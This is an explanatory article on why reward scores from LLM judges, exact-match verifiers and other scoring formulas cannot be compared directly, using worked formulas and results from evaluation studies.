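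Noise of this size matters much less for a mean than for a single answer. If the errors are independent, a standard deviation of 3 marks per essay becomes about 0.4 marks for the average of 60 essays. A judge can also rank many answers well despite noise. *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026) ran a judge five times on each of 30 answers, and the standard deviation of its scores rose from 0.07 at temperature 0 to 1.01 at temperature 1. The judge's average scores had a rank correlation of 0.88 with the true order at both temperatures.

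Severity doesn't average out this way, because every score contains it. Sunkavalli concludes that repeated calls make a score more stable but no more accurate. In an extreme case, the physics judge reproduced its own ranking of the essays fairly well from run to run, but that ranking had almost no correlation with the human one. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) similarly found that 12 of 15 expected orderings of models held in every rerun of one judge, while only 8 held under every change of judge.

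### How judges use a scale

Judges use few of the 101 scores available on a scale from 0 to 100. Gondara and colleagues had three judges score the same 15,406 answers in five formats. On the 0-to-100 scale, each judge used only 33 to 37 different values, and between 75% and 99.6% of the scores were multiples of five. If such a judge's scores are divided by 100 to give rewards, 0.80 and 0.85 are in practice neighbouring scores, and 0.82 is rare.

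Among the scores a judge does use, some are far more common than others. Gondara and colleagues measured this with the probability that two randomly chosen answers get the same score. For one judge it was 0.143, the same as if the judge spread its scores evenly over 1/0.143 = 7 levels. Across the three judges and two ways of counting, the 0-to-100 scale was equivalent to 7 to 12 evenly used levels, and the 1-to-5 scale to 3.3 to 4.4. The larger scale is therefore only two or three times as fine as the smaller one, although it has about twenty times as many values.

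Judges also tend to give high scores. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) found that ratings were high and close together, and that when a judge rated the same answer repeatedly, about one rating in five differed from its most frequent one. If a judge gives most answers an 8 or a 9 out of 10, then 0.8 is one of its lower scores, even though it looks high.

Researchers haven't settled which scale works best. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compared score ranges on six benchmarks and found that judges agreed most closely with people on a 0-to-5 scale and least on a 0-to-10 scale. Score labels can also matter. In *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), replacing the usual labels with Roman numerals mostly raised GPT-4o's correlation with the correct scores but generally lowered it for three other judges.

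### Scoring against comparing

A developer can avoid the scale by asking the judge which of two answers is better. Yu used the LunarLander simulation again to test whether this works better than scoring. Two judges evaluated 2,046 text descriptions of what the spacecraft did from a given moment on, rather than ordinary answers to questions. They scored each description from 0 to 10, ranked descriptions in groups, and compared them in pairs. The simulation's reward determined the correct order. The table shows the share of pairs that each method ordered correctly, counting a tie as half right, so guessing would give 50%.

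| Judge | Scoring | Ranking a group | Comparing two | Pairs with tied scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 57.1% | 64.3% | 65.2% | 47% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash (stronger) | 55.3% | 65.7% | 66.0% | 50% |

The stronger judge was better at ranking but worse at scoring. It gave 274 descriptions a 0 and 731 a 9, so two values made up about half of its scores, and half of the pairs tied as a result. Evidently it could distinguish between descriptions that it scored the same. From the figures in the table, when two descriptions got different scores, the order was right about 61% of the time, not far below the judge's accuracy in ranking.

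The accuracies are low partly because the simulation's reward is a questionable standard. A spacecraft standing still on the pad gets no landing bonus if its engines are firing slightly. The judges' instructions didn't mention engines, and their judgments often differed from the reward in such cases.

Comparison also has a weakness, because judges may favour an answer for its position. Gondara and colleagues had judges compare every pair of answers to a question, but showed each pair in only one order. On questions with four answers, one judge chose the first-listed answer 67.5% of the time and another chose the last-listed 44.6% of the time. Without a preference for position, each figure would be about 25%. The comparisons agreed with GPT-4's ratings of the same answers less well than 0-to-100 scores did. Yu showed the pairs in both orders, which may explain much of the difference between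 the two results.

Comparisons also don't measure how good an answer is on an absolute scale. If a developer turns them into a win rate, 0.8 means that an answer beat 80% of its opponents, so the best of four bad answers can have a higher win rate than the second best of four excellent ones. Scores and comparisons can also disagree about the same pair of answers. *FairJudge*, which trains a judge partly to fix this, shows cases in which a judge scores one answer higher but prefers the other in a direct comparison.

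### When rules decide first

Some developers use rules where they work and a judge for the rest. *SearchArt* (2026), a project at Huawei Cloud that trains models to research questions on the web, first applies rules such as exact match, numerical consistency and equality of sets. If the rules confirm the answer, it gets a score of 1. If they are inconclusive, for instance because the answer uses another name for the same person or is in another language, a judge compares the answer with the reference and returns a score from 0 to 1. The judge is more flexible than the rules but gives less stable rewards.

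The mean of such a reward contains two kinds of verdict. If the rules confirm a share a of the answers and the judge gives the others an average of m, then

$$\text{mean} = a + (1 - a)\,m.$$

In a hypothetical example, a mean of 0.8 could come from rules that confirm 60% of the answers and a judge that averages 0.5 on the rest, or from rules that confirm 20% and a judge that averages 0.75 on the rest. The second mean depends much more on the judge. If a new judge scored the remaining answers 0.1 higher, the first mean would rise to 0.84 and the second to 0.88.

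The mixture can also change during training, because the policy can learn to write its answers in a form that the rules recognise. If the judge used to give those answers 0.9, each now gets 1. A developer can detect this by separately recording the share of answers that the rules confirm and the judge's average score.

*SearchArt* adds two terms to this outcome score, one for correctly formatted tool calls and one for the number of steps the model takes. The step term ranges from −1, for far too few or far too many steps, to 1, for a suitable number. The total reward is therefore no longer on a scale from 0 to 1.

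## Why does 0.8 from a judge not rank below 0.9 on exact match?

A policy that scores 0.8 from a judge may give better answers than one that scores 0.9 on exact match. The two scores can differ in what they measure, their units, their errors and the questions they cover. Ranking 0.8 below 0.9 means assuming that none of these differences matters.

### Property, unit, errors and questions

Exact match measures whether a final answer agrees with a reference. A judge measures whatever its prompt specifies, which may be the same thing or something else. *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (2026) uses two judge prompts with the same scale from 1 to 5, one for truthfulness and the other for consistency with a reference. Under the truthfulness prompt, the judge is supposed to give a high score to an answer that declines to repeat a popular misconception. Exact match would give that answer 0 if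 it doesn't contain the reference.

An accurate judge can give the same outputs very different scores for two properties. In *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (2026), a judge scored the same 100 outputs for both properties, averaging 3.21 for factuality and 4.34 for fluency. People using the same rubric averaged 3.17 and 4.39, so the gap of more than a point comes from the choice of property and not from the judge's mistakes.

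Even when both scores concern correctness, exact match gives the share of answers that match the reference, while many judges give an average of grades that allow partial credit. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) uses a metric in which a judge gives an answer 4 points for full agreement with the reference, 2 for partial agreement and 0 for none. The judge grades each answer twice, with the order of answer and reference swapped, and the metric divides the points by 4 and averages the two results. A policy could average 0.8 with 80% of its answers fully right and 20% wrong, or with 60% fully right and 40% partly right. If exact match accepted all the fully right answers and no others, it would score the first policy 0.8 and the second 0.6.

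Rule-based verifiers and judges also tend to make different errors. Verifiers mostly err by rejecting correct answers, which makes their scores too low, while judges err in both directions. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) notes that judges without a reference tend to give wrong answers too much credit, while judges that rely only on references give low scores to correct answers that the references omit.

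Graded scales add another kind of error. *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026) tested judges that rate how relevant a passage is to a search. The judges rarely gave an irrelevant passage the top grade, but they often gave it a middling one. Such grades raise the mean, whereas exact match gives 0 to every answer it rejects.

Finally, the scores usually cover different questions, since developers mostly use judges where answers are too long or varied for exact match. Su and colleagues used the same judge to mark a mathematics test and a test on other subjects, and a model's score could differ greatly between the two. Qwen2.5-7B, the model they started from, scored 43.4% on mathematics and 15.0% on the other subjects, while DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B scored 26.6% and 21.7%.

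The smaller model was 17 points ahead on mathematics but 7 points behind on the other subjects. A developer can't correct for harder questions by adding a fixed number of points, because scores dropped by 28 points for one model and 5 for the other.

### Three scores for the same ten answers

An invented example shows how much the unit and the errors can affect the score when the questions and answers stay the same. A policy answers eight of ten questions correctly. Exact match rejects one of the correct answers because its wording differs from the reference. A yes/no judge accepts all eight correct answers and one of the two wrong ones. A graded judge gives each correct answer 0.9 and each wrong answer 0.4.

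| Answers | Exact match | Yes/no judge | Graded judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 correct, worded like the reference | 1 each | 1 each | 0.9 each |
| 1 correct, worded differently | 0 | 1 | 0.9 |
| 1 wrong but convincing | 0 | 1 | 0.4 |
| 1 wrong | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |
| **Mean** | **0.7** | **0.9** | **0.8** |

The policy is equally good in all three columns, so the differences between 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 come entirely from the reward functions. The graded judge's mean equals the true share of correct answers here only by coincidence. If five of the ten answers were correct, the judge's mean would be (5 × 0.9 + 5 × 0.4) / 10 = 0.65.

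The same score can also reflect different results. The yes/no judge gives 0.9 to this policy, which got two questions wrong. The graded judge would give 0.9 to a policy that got every question right, because 0.9 is the highest score it gives any answer in the example.

### From a mean score to the share of correct answers

A short formula connects the mean score to the share of correct answers. Suppose a reward function scores N answers and a share q of them is correct. Let m₁ be the mean score of the correct answers and m₀ the mean score of the wrong ones. The qN correct answers then contribute qN × m₁ points in total, and the (1 − q)N wrong answers contribute (1 − q)N × m₀. Adding these and dividing by N gives

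$$\text{mean score} = q\,m_1 + (1-q)\,m_0.$$

In the ten-answer example, q is 0.8. Exact match accepts seven of the eight correct answers and no wrong ones, so m₁ = 0.875 and m₀ = 0, and the mean is 0.7. The yes/no judge has m₁ = 1 and m₀ = 0.5, so its mean is 0.9. The graded judge has m₁ = 0.9 and m₀ = 0.4, so its mean is 0.8.

For yes/no judges, the formula is a standard result from medical statistics, where researchers use it to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language models. In that version, m₁ is the judge's recall, which the paper calls sensitivity, and m₀ is the share of wrong answers the judge accepts. The formula also holds for grades, because it only splits an average into two groups.

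Solving for q gives

$$q = \frac{\text{mean score} - m_0}{m_1 - m_0}.$$

The table applies this to three invented judges that all report a mean of 0.8.

| Mean score of correct answers (m₁) | Mean score of wrong answers (m₀) | Share of correct answers (q) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.70 | 40% |
| 0.90 | 0.40 | 80% |
| 0.85 | 0.20 | 92% |

Suppose another policy scores 0.9 on exact match and exactly 90% of its answers are correct. It is far better than the policy in the first row and slightly worse than the one in the last row. The judge gives both of those policies 0.8, so we can't tell from that score whether a policy is better or worse than the one scored by exact match.

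An m₀ as high as 0.70 is plausible for a judge without a reference. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* had 12 judges rate pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. On a scale from 1 to 10, the preferred answers often averaged above 8, but two judges gave even the rejected answers an average between 7 and 8. Rejected answers aren't necessarily wrong, so their averages may overstate the scores the judges would give wrong answers.

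Scores from judges like these are hard to interpret because m₁ and m₀ are close together. The first judge in the table gives a mean score of 0.70 when no answers are correct and 0.95 when all are, so a rise of 0.05 represents 20 more correct answers out of 100. With the last judge, the same rise represents about 8. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that correcting a judge's score becomes unstable when the gap between m₁ and m₀ is small, since a small error in any of the numbers produces a large error in q.

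A judge can overestimate the accuracy of weak policies and underestimate that of strong ones. Lee and colleagues consider a judge that accepts 90% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones. If half the answers are correct, its average score is 0.60, which is too high. If 95% are correct, its average score is 0.87, which is too low. The wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected answers cancel out when 75% are correct. An improvement from 50% to 95% correct therefore raises the judge's score by only 27 points instead of 45.

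The values of m₁ and m₀ depend on the policy as well as the judge. A judge may grade a near miss higher than nonsense, and it may accept a confident mistake more often than a hesitant one. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that two policies each answer 70% of the questions correctly and the judge gives their correct answers 0.9. If one policy's wrong answers average 0.4 and the other's average 0.6, the policies score 0.75 and 0.81. A developer who corrected both scores with the same m₀ would wrongly conclude that the second policy was correct more often.

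### What each score guarantees

A high exact-match score gives a lower bound on the share of correct answers, provided that the verifier's precision is high and the references are right. If the score is 0.9 and the precision is 99%, then

$$q \geq 0.9 \times 0.99 = 0.891,$$

so at least 89% of the answers are correct. Any correct answers that the verifier rejected would only raise this share. The policy's true accuracy must therefore be between 89% and 100%, even if nobody has measured the verifier's recall.

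This guarantee is less useful at low scores. With the same precision, an exact-match score of 0.3 implies that at least 30% of the answers are correct, but the true share could be much higher if the verifier rejects many correct answers. The guarantee also depends on the verifier's precision on the answers being scored, and the 99% that Huang and colleagues measured may not hold for complicated formulas.

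A score of 0.8 from an unexamined judge gives no such bound. If the judge gives wrong answers 0.8 on average, the policy may have produced no correct answers. Lee and colleagues describe the extreme case, in which a judge accepts every answer and the score is 1 whatever the true accuracy is.

*Catching One in Five* (2026) reports a real case of this problem. A judge looking for defects in the work of AI agents that handle transactions reported none in one batch, but human reviewers confirmed 23. The usual correction couldn't recover them from a reported rate of 0%. The paper concludes that without independent data, such as human labels, a reported rate of 0% puts no limit on the true number of defects.

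The difference in guarantees comes from what developers know about each reward function. If they know how a judge treats wrong answers, its score can also give a bound. Suppose they know only that wrong answers average 0.4. No answer can score above 1, so a mean of 0.8 requires at least

$$q \geq \frac{0.8 - 0.4}{1 - 0.4} \approx 0.67.$$

A yes/no judge with known precision gives a lower bound on the share of correct answers, as exact match does. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), which tests models on questions about statutes, a judge and human raters marked GPT-4o's answers. The judge accepted 62.1% of the answers, and its precision was 98.6%, meaning that the human raters agreed with 98.6% of those acceptances. If this precision held for another policy, a score of 0.8 from the judge would imply that at least 79% of the policy's answers were correct.

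### When the two scores are nearly comparable

The scores are easiest to compare when the judge gives yes/no verdicts on answers to the same questions, using the same reference answers as exact match. Both scores then estimate the share of answers that agree with the references, and only their errors differ.

Suppose exact match accepts 92% of correct answers and 1% of wrong ones, while the judge accepts 98% and 3%, respectively. These rates are invented but plausible for mathematics. The formula gives the following scores for the same answers.

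| Share of correct answers | Exact match | Yes/no judge | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.465 | 0.505 | 0.040 |
| 80% | 0.738 | 0.790 | 0.052 |
| 100% | 0.920 | 0.980 | 0.060 |

The judge's score is 4 to 6 points higher throughout, so a reader can roughly compare the two scores by allowing for that gap. With these rates, a judge score of 0.8 means that 81% of the answers are correct, and an exact-match score of 0.9 means 98%, so the policy with 0.8 is worse here. But an exact-match score of 0.76 would mean 82%, which is slightly better than the judge's 0.8, so even in this favourable case the raw scores can give the wrong order when they are close.

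Error rates this small are realistic for some tasks. Huang and colleagues compared GPT-4o's verdicts on whether answers matched their references with human verdicts, and found an F1 score of 0.98. F1 combines precision and recall into one number with a maximum of 1.

A judge's scores can also be close to the correct ones when it checks specific criteria. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Claude Haiku 4.5 checked 180 short science answers against ten criteria each. It got 4.7% of the verdicts wrong, and its totals were 0.46 criteria too high on average, or about 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. The errors clustered by question, so the average could differ on other questions.

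A judge can agree with people on most answers and still produce an inaccurate mean. In *Beyond Case Law*, the judge agreed with the human raters on 88.3% of the answers, but it accepted 62.1% of them, while the raters accepted 72.0%. Its score was about 10 points too low because nearly all of the disagreements were over answers that the raters accepted and the judge rejected. It accepted only 85% of the answers that the raters called correct, and 3% of those they called wrong. Some of the answers it rejected were consistent with the facts but less specific than it required. If its errors had been split evenly between the two directions, the mean would have been accurate at the same rate of agreement.

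Sharing references makes the two scores easier to compare, but it doesn't make either one an accurate measure of correctness. If a reference is wrong or lists only some of the good answers, both the judge and exact match may reject a correct answer. The two scores may then agree closely even though both are too low.

The comparison is roughly sound if the judge's and the verifier's error rates are known, small and similar for both policies. A developer can estimate these rates by having people label a sample of the answers. Without such a sample, scores from a judge with the same references are still more comparable to exact-match scores than graded scores from a judge without references, but the size of the remaining gap is unknown.

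### When the judge measures something else

The formula for q doesn't help if the judge scores a different property, such as clarity. Suppose correct and wrong answers are equally clear and both average 0.8. Then m₁ = m₀ = 0.8, so the mean is 0.8 however many answers are correct, and the formula would require dividing by zero. Even if the judge measures clarity perfectly, knowing its error rate can't convert its score into a measure of correctness.

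Educational testing has dealt with the same problem for decades, because schools and states often want to compare results from different tests. *The Invariance of Latent and Observed Linking Functions* (Dorans, 2014) explains that two test scores must measure the same dimension before anyone can equate them, though that dimension may be a complex mixture of skills. The National Research Council's *Uncommon Measures* (1999) contrasts test scores with temperatures. Celsius and Fahrenheit measure the same thing, so 35°C is always 95°F, but no exact conversion exists between different educational tests. Similarly, rescaling a clarity score to run from 0 to 1 changes its units, but the score still measures clarity.

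Suppose a company already has a reliable database of answers and wants a policy to explain them to customers. A policy that scores 0.8 for clarity may serve the company better than one that scores 0.9 on exact match but gives explanations customers can't follow. For a policy that calculates drug doses, correctness would matter far more. The developer has to decide how to weigh clarity against correctness for each application, because the right balance can't be worked out from the two scores.

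## How much do scores change when another reward function scores the same answers?

Scoring the same answer with another reward function can change its score by more than 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1. Mean scores may barely change, or they may change by more than 0.5. Large differences between policies usually remain if the two functions measure nearly the same thing, though policies with close scores may swap ranks. Even large differences can reverse if the functions measure different things.

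### One answer, four scores

*Self-Improvement of Open-Ended and Long-Form Responses via Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Liang, Li and colleagues) shows two answers to the request "Sign the petition to save The Exorcist!", which also asked for 66 words. One supports the petition in 58 words, and the other objects, in 688 words, that nobody can literally save a work of fiction. Four reward functions and a person scored both answers.

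| Scorer | What it measures | 58-word answer | 688-word answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | Words shared with the reference, in the same order | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| BERTScore | Similarity in meaning to the reference | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| GRM-llama-3B | Predicted preference, without a reference | 0.22 | 0.37 |
| PrefBERT | Predicted human rating, with a reference | 0.82 | 0.45 |
| Person | Quality from 1 to 5 | 4 | 1 |

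The short answer's scores range from 0.08 to 0.82. BERTScore gives it 0.80, close to PrefBERT's score, but that 0.80 doesn't indicate quality because BERTScore gives the bad answer a slightly higher score. ROUGE-L and PrefBERT rank the short answer first, while BERTScore and GRM-llama-3B rank the long one first.

Liang and colleagues, who developed PrefBERT, chose this example to illustrate its advantages, so the example doesn't show how often the four functions disagree. The human rating is also debatable because the short answer praises the film, but the reference is about a television series that FOX had cancelled.

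### Five rewards applied to each other's answers

*Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) compared five methods for training models to make fewer false statements. The original papers on these methods used different models, training data, test questions and judges, so their results weren't comparable. Amatya and colleagues therefore trained a copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with each method.

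The five copies and the original model, which the researchers call untrained, answered the same test questions: 1,000 short factual questions from SimpleQA, 817 questions from TruthfulQA (which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions), 495 requests for biographies, and 253 other requests for information, called Alpaca-Fact. No method did significantly better than the untrained model, apart from two small or misleading exceptions on the longer answers.

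The methods reward different things:

- FLAME rewards the share of an answer's claims that the evidence supports.
- FactAlign rewards a combination of that share and the number of supported claims, and also labels individual sentences.
- KnowRL gives 2 points for a correct answer, 1 for declining to answer and −1 for a wrong answer, with further terms for format and supported facts.
- FactGRPO gives −1 if the response isn't in the required format. Otherwise, its reward depends mainly on the numbers of supported and total claims.
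- FAITH gives between −2 and 2 points, depending partly on whether the model appears to know the answer.

Amatya and colleagues then scored each model's answers with every method's reward. The first row of the table gives the untrained model's mean, and the other rows give the difference from that mean. Asterisks mark statistically significant differences.

| Answers from | FLAME reward | FactAlign reward | KnowRL reward | FactGRPO reward | FAITH reward |
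|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 1.13 | −1.15 | −0.392 | −1.000 | 3.85 |
| FLAME | −0.09* | −0.25* | +0.050* | 0.000 | +2.16 |
| FactAlign | −0.01 | +0.05* | +0.026 | 0.000 | +0.03 |
| KnowRL | −0.12* | +0.03 | +0.004 | 0.000 | −0.32 |
| FactGRPO | −0.40* | −2.24* | −0.349* | +1.028* | −3.97 |

Scores can be compared only within a column, because the columns have different units. The FLAME, FactAlign and FAITH rewards are per thousand words. The KnowRL reward is per response to a short question, and the FactGRPO reward is per response to a request for a longer text.

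The table leaves out the answers of the model trained with FAITH, so it doesn't show how the FAITH reward scores them. Most of those answers were one word long, and a reward of 1 for a one-word answer would become 1,000 per thousand words.

Only two of the other four rewards, FactAlign's and FactGRPO's, give their own model's answers the highest mean. FactGRPO's answers lead under its own reward because every other model's answers fail the reward's format check and get exactly −1. FactGRPO's answers average 0.028, partly because some of them also fail the check. Under each of the four rewards other than its own, FactGRPO's answers have the lowest mean of any model in the table.

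Training a model on a reward doesn't necessarily raise its score on that reward. The FLAME reward gives the untrained model's answers a higher mean score than those of the model trained on it. This may be because FLAME uses the reward to rank pairs of answers before training, and doesn't score the new answers the model produces during training.

### A different judge

Amatya and colleagues tested the effect of the judge by having GPT-4o label each short answer as correct, incorrect or not attempted, then repeating the grading with GPT-OSS-120B. The table gives the share of correct answers on TruthfulQA.

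| Model | GPT-4o | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.416 | 0.466 |
| FLAME | 0.424 | 0.471 |
| FactAlign | 0.435 | 0.469 |
| KnowRL | 0.403 | 0.459 |
| FactGRPO | 0.231 | 0.294 |
| FAITH | 0.170 | 0.186 |

Every model scored higher with GPT-OSS-120B as the judge than with GPT-4o, by between 1.6 and 6.3 points. FactAlign ranked first with GPT-4o, and FLAME ranked first with GPT-OSS-120B. The gap between the two was small in both cases, about nine answers out of 817 with GPT-4o and two with GPT-OSS-120B.

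The large losses appeared with both judges. FactGRPO scored 18.5 points below the untrained model with GPT-4o as the judge and 17.2 points below it with GPT-OSS-120B. FAITH scored 24.6 and 28.0 points below it, respectively. Either judge is enough to show that these two methods did badly on TruthfulQA, but not to choose between FLAME and FactAlign.

The judges disagreed about individual answers much more than these means suggest. The second judge changed up to a third of the labels. Many of the changes must have cancelled out or been switches between "incorrect" and "not attempted", which don't affect the share of correct answers.

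GPT-OSS-120B also failed to grade up to 58 of the 817 answers, and its scores exclude them. This exclusion can't explain the whole rise for the untrained model. Even if 58 of that model's answers were ungraded and all were wrong, its accuracy would be 0.466 × 759/817 = 0.433, still above its 0.416 under GPT-4o.

On SimpleQA, switching judges changed no model's accuracy by more than 0.4 points. The questions have short answers that are easier to check. Most of the models also declined to answer over 80% of the questions, which left few answers for the judges to disagree about.

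Some developers deliberately use different judges for training and testing. *Rufus-Air* (2026) describes a search agent whose training reward comes from Qwen3-32B, because the judge has to score 512 attempts at every step. A stronger judge scores the agent in the final evaluation, so the last training reward and the test score aren't directly comparable.

### A different formula for the same verdicts

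Scores can also change when the judge and all its verdicts stay the same. On SimpleQA, a developer can divide the number of correct answers by the total number of questions or by the number the model attempted. The table gives both scores, using GPT-4o's labels.

| Model | Questions declined | Correct, of all questions | Correct, of attempted questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 81.2% | 3.4% | 18.1% |
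| FLAME | 85.1% | 3.2% | 21.5% |
| FactGRPO | 41.4% | 5.2% | 8.9% |
| FAITH | 0.0% | 4.9% | 4.9% |

FactGRPO has the highest score by the first formula, but less than half of FLAME's score by the second. The first formula suits a user who wants as many correct answers as possible, and the second suits a user who wants to trust the answers the model does give.

The second formula can give a model a higher score even when it gets fewer questions right. Amatya and colleagues used 500 SimpleQA questions to test the trained model that KnowRL's developers published. Its accuracy on attempted questions was 5.71%, compared with 2.00% before training. But it declined 93% of the questions and got only two right, while the earlier model got nine right. As a share of all 500 questions, accuracy fell from 1.8% to 0.4%.

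Answers with nothing to score cause a similar problem. For the longer texts, Amatya and colleagues used VeriScore, which extracts an answer's factual claims and checks each one against ten web search results. An answer's precision is the share of its claims that the results support. They gave answers with no claims a precision of 0, and under this rule FAITH's precision on Alpaca-Fact was 0.101. It was 0.781 when they left those answers out.

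Precision doesn't reward an answer for containing more facts, so VeriScore combines it with a form of recall. If an answer has T claims and the search results support S of them, the formulas are

$$P = \frac{S}{T}, \qquad R_K = \min\left(1, \frac{S}{K}\right), \qquad F_1@K = \frac{2PR_K}{P + R_K}.$$

K is the number of supported claims an answer needs for full recall. If an answer has 20 claims and 10 are supported, its precision is 0.5 for any K. With K = 5, it has full recall and an F₁ of 0.67. The F₁ falls to 0.50 with K = 20 and 0.41 with K = 29.

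Developers can set K to the median number of claims in the answers they are comparing. Adding a model to the comparison can then change every other model's score. Amatya and colleagues scored the same biographies with the K values set this way for five groups of models. The table shows the smallest, middle and largest values.

| Model | K = 5 | K = 20 | K = 29 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FactGRPO | 0.464 | 0.399 | 0.347 |
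| Untrained | 0.442 | 0.371 | 0.331 |
| FLAME | 0.435 | 0.367 | 0.326 |
| FactAlign | 0.427 | 0.357 | 0.315 |
| KnowRL | 0.421 | 0.350 | 0.311 |
| FAITH | 0.164 | 0.049 | 0.034 |

Each score falls by more than 0.1 from the first column to the last, but the order stays the same. On Alpaca-Fact, however, FactAlign and KnowRL, which never differed by more than 0.004, swapped places at some values of K. In the main comparison, raising K from 20 to 23 made FactGRPO's one significant gain on biographies disappear.

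Changing the evidence had a larger effect on the ranking. When Amatya and colleagues checked the biography claims against each person's Wikipedia article instead of web search results, the untrained model's precision fell from 0.351 to 0.140. FactGRPO and FLAME moved from below the untrained model to above it, and FactGRPO's lead was statistically significant. A true claim missing from the article counts as false, so part of the drop comes from what Wikipedia leaves out.

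Even repeating the same procedure can give different results. When Amatya and colleagues ran VeriScore twice on the same answers, it extracted identical lists of claims for fewer than half of the answers.

### A different way to find the final answer

A small experiment with Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct compared three methods of finding the final number in the same 500 responses to GSM8K math problems. A judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, separately identified the final answer in each response. The scores below are calculated from the published counts.

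| Method | What counts as correct | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient | The correct number appears anywhere in the response | 0.384 |
| Last number | The last number in the response is correct | 0.266 |
| Strict tag | The number inside the requested tags is correct | 0.092 |
| Judge | The final answer that the judge identified is correct | 0.280 |

All three methods compare a number with the same reference, but the highest score is four times the lowest. The lenient method accepted 57 responses that the judge marked wrong, often because the right number appeared somewhere in the working. The strict method rejected 96 of the 140 that the judge marked correct, mostly because they lacked the tags. The last-number method came closest to the judge, and its few errors partly cancelled out.

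The scoring method can also determine whether training seems to have worked. In one run, the developer used the lenient score as the reward, and it rose from 0.377 to 0.498. On the same responses, the last-number score rose from 0.258 to 0.335. But the share of responses with the requested tags fell from 0.390 to 0.062, so the strict score, which requires those tags, could be at most 0.062 after training, below the 0.092 in the table for the model before training. This was a single run of a very small model, so the gains could differ in another run.

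*Agent-as-Tool* (2025) tests a model that answers questions using web search. It reports both exact match and cover exact match, which accepts any answer that contains the reference answer. On Bamboogle, a set of multi-step questions, the model scored 63.2% on exact match and 75.2% on cover exact match. On another set, it scored 37.2% and 57.4%.

The model's lead over Search-R1, an earlier search model, changed much less. On Bamboogle, the lead was 4.8 points on exact match and 3.2 on cover exact match. The higher scores aren't necessarily more accurate, because cover exact match can also accept an answer that contains the reference answer alongside a wrong one.

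### Full and partial credit

Partial credit can more than double a score. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) introduces a benchmark of 108 computer tasks, such as collecting receipts from several applications and submitting an expense claim. The median task takes a person about 1.6 hours. Tasks have 27 checkpoints on average, and an agent gets a score from 0 to 1 for the final state of the computer.

*RSIAgent* (2026) gives the formulas for turning these task scores into two results for the whole benchmark. If sᵢ is the score on task i and N is the number of tasks, then

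$$\text{partial} = \frac{100}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} s_i, \qquad \text{binary} = \frac{100}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\{s_i = 1\}.$$

The binary score is the percentage of tasks that the agent completed in full. It can never be higher than the partial score, which also includes credit for unfinished tasks. We can calculate the average credit on those tasks by subtracting the binary score from the partial score and dividing by the share of unfinished tasks. The last column of the table shows this average for several agents in *OSWorld 2.0*. "Batched" agents can take several actions at each step.

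| Agent | Binary | Partial | Average credit on unfinished tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, batched | 20.6 | 54.8 | 43% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, single actions | 18.5 | 49.3 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, batched | 18.2 | 48.9 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, single actions | 13.9 | 49.1 | 41% |
| GPT-5.5, batched | 13.0 | 49.5 | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, single actions | 8.3 | 41.5 | 36% |
| Kimi 2.6, single actions | 4.6 | 22.1 | 18% |

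The same runs by the best agent score 20.6 when only completed tasks count and 54.8 with partial credit. A reader who saw only the partial-credit score might think the agent could complete about half the tasks, when it completed about a fifth.

Four agents have partial-credit scores between 48.9 and 49.5, but their binary scores, which count only fully completed tasks, range from 13.0 to 18.5. GPT-5.5 is slightly ahead of the batched Claude Opus 4.7 on partial credit but 5.2 points behind it on the binary score. That gap is about six of the 108 tasks, so chance could explain much of it. Kimi 2.6 is far behind these agents on both scores.

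The leading positions can swap too. *Qwen-CUA* (2026) reports a binary score of 21.2 for its largest model, 0.6 points ahead of the best agent in the table on full completion, and a partial score of 53.3, 1.5 points behind that agent on partial credit. The two papers' results come from separate tests, so these differences don't come only from the scoring.

An agent that fills in most of an expense claim may be no use to someone who needs it submitted, so the binary score is more relevant to them. A developer who wants to know whether a weak agent is improving may learn more from the partial score, because the binary score stays at 0 until the agent finishes a task.

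### People instead of a judge

Replacing a model judge with people can reverse even a large difference in scores. In *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation*, Li, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on several rewards, including GRM-llama-3B and PrefBERT. GPT-4 rated the models' answers to all the test questions from 1 to 5. Four of the paper's authors rated a sample using the same criteria, without seeing which model had written each answer. The table gives the mean ratings for each of the three sources of questions.

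| Model | Rater | ELI5 | LongForm | Alpaca |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | GPT-4 | 3.90 | 2.88 | 3.75 |
| Before training | People | 3.31 | 3.30 | 3.20 |
| Trained on GRM-llama-3B | GPT-4 | 4.29 | 3.37 | 4.07 |
| Trained on GRM-llama-3B | People | 2.30 | 2.50 | 2.75 |
| Trained on PrefBERT | GPT-4 | 4.09 | 3.54 | 4.16 |
| Trained on PrefBERT | People | 3.55 | 3.60 | 3.50 |

GPT-4 scored the answers to all three kinds of question higher after training on GRM-llama-3B, but human raters scored them lower, by between 0.45 and 1.01 points. Both GPT-4 and the human raters scored the answers higher after training on PrefBERT.

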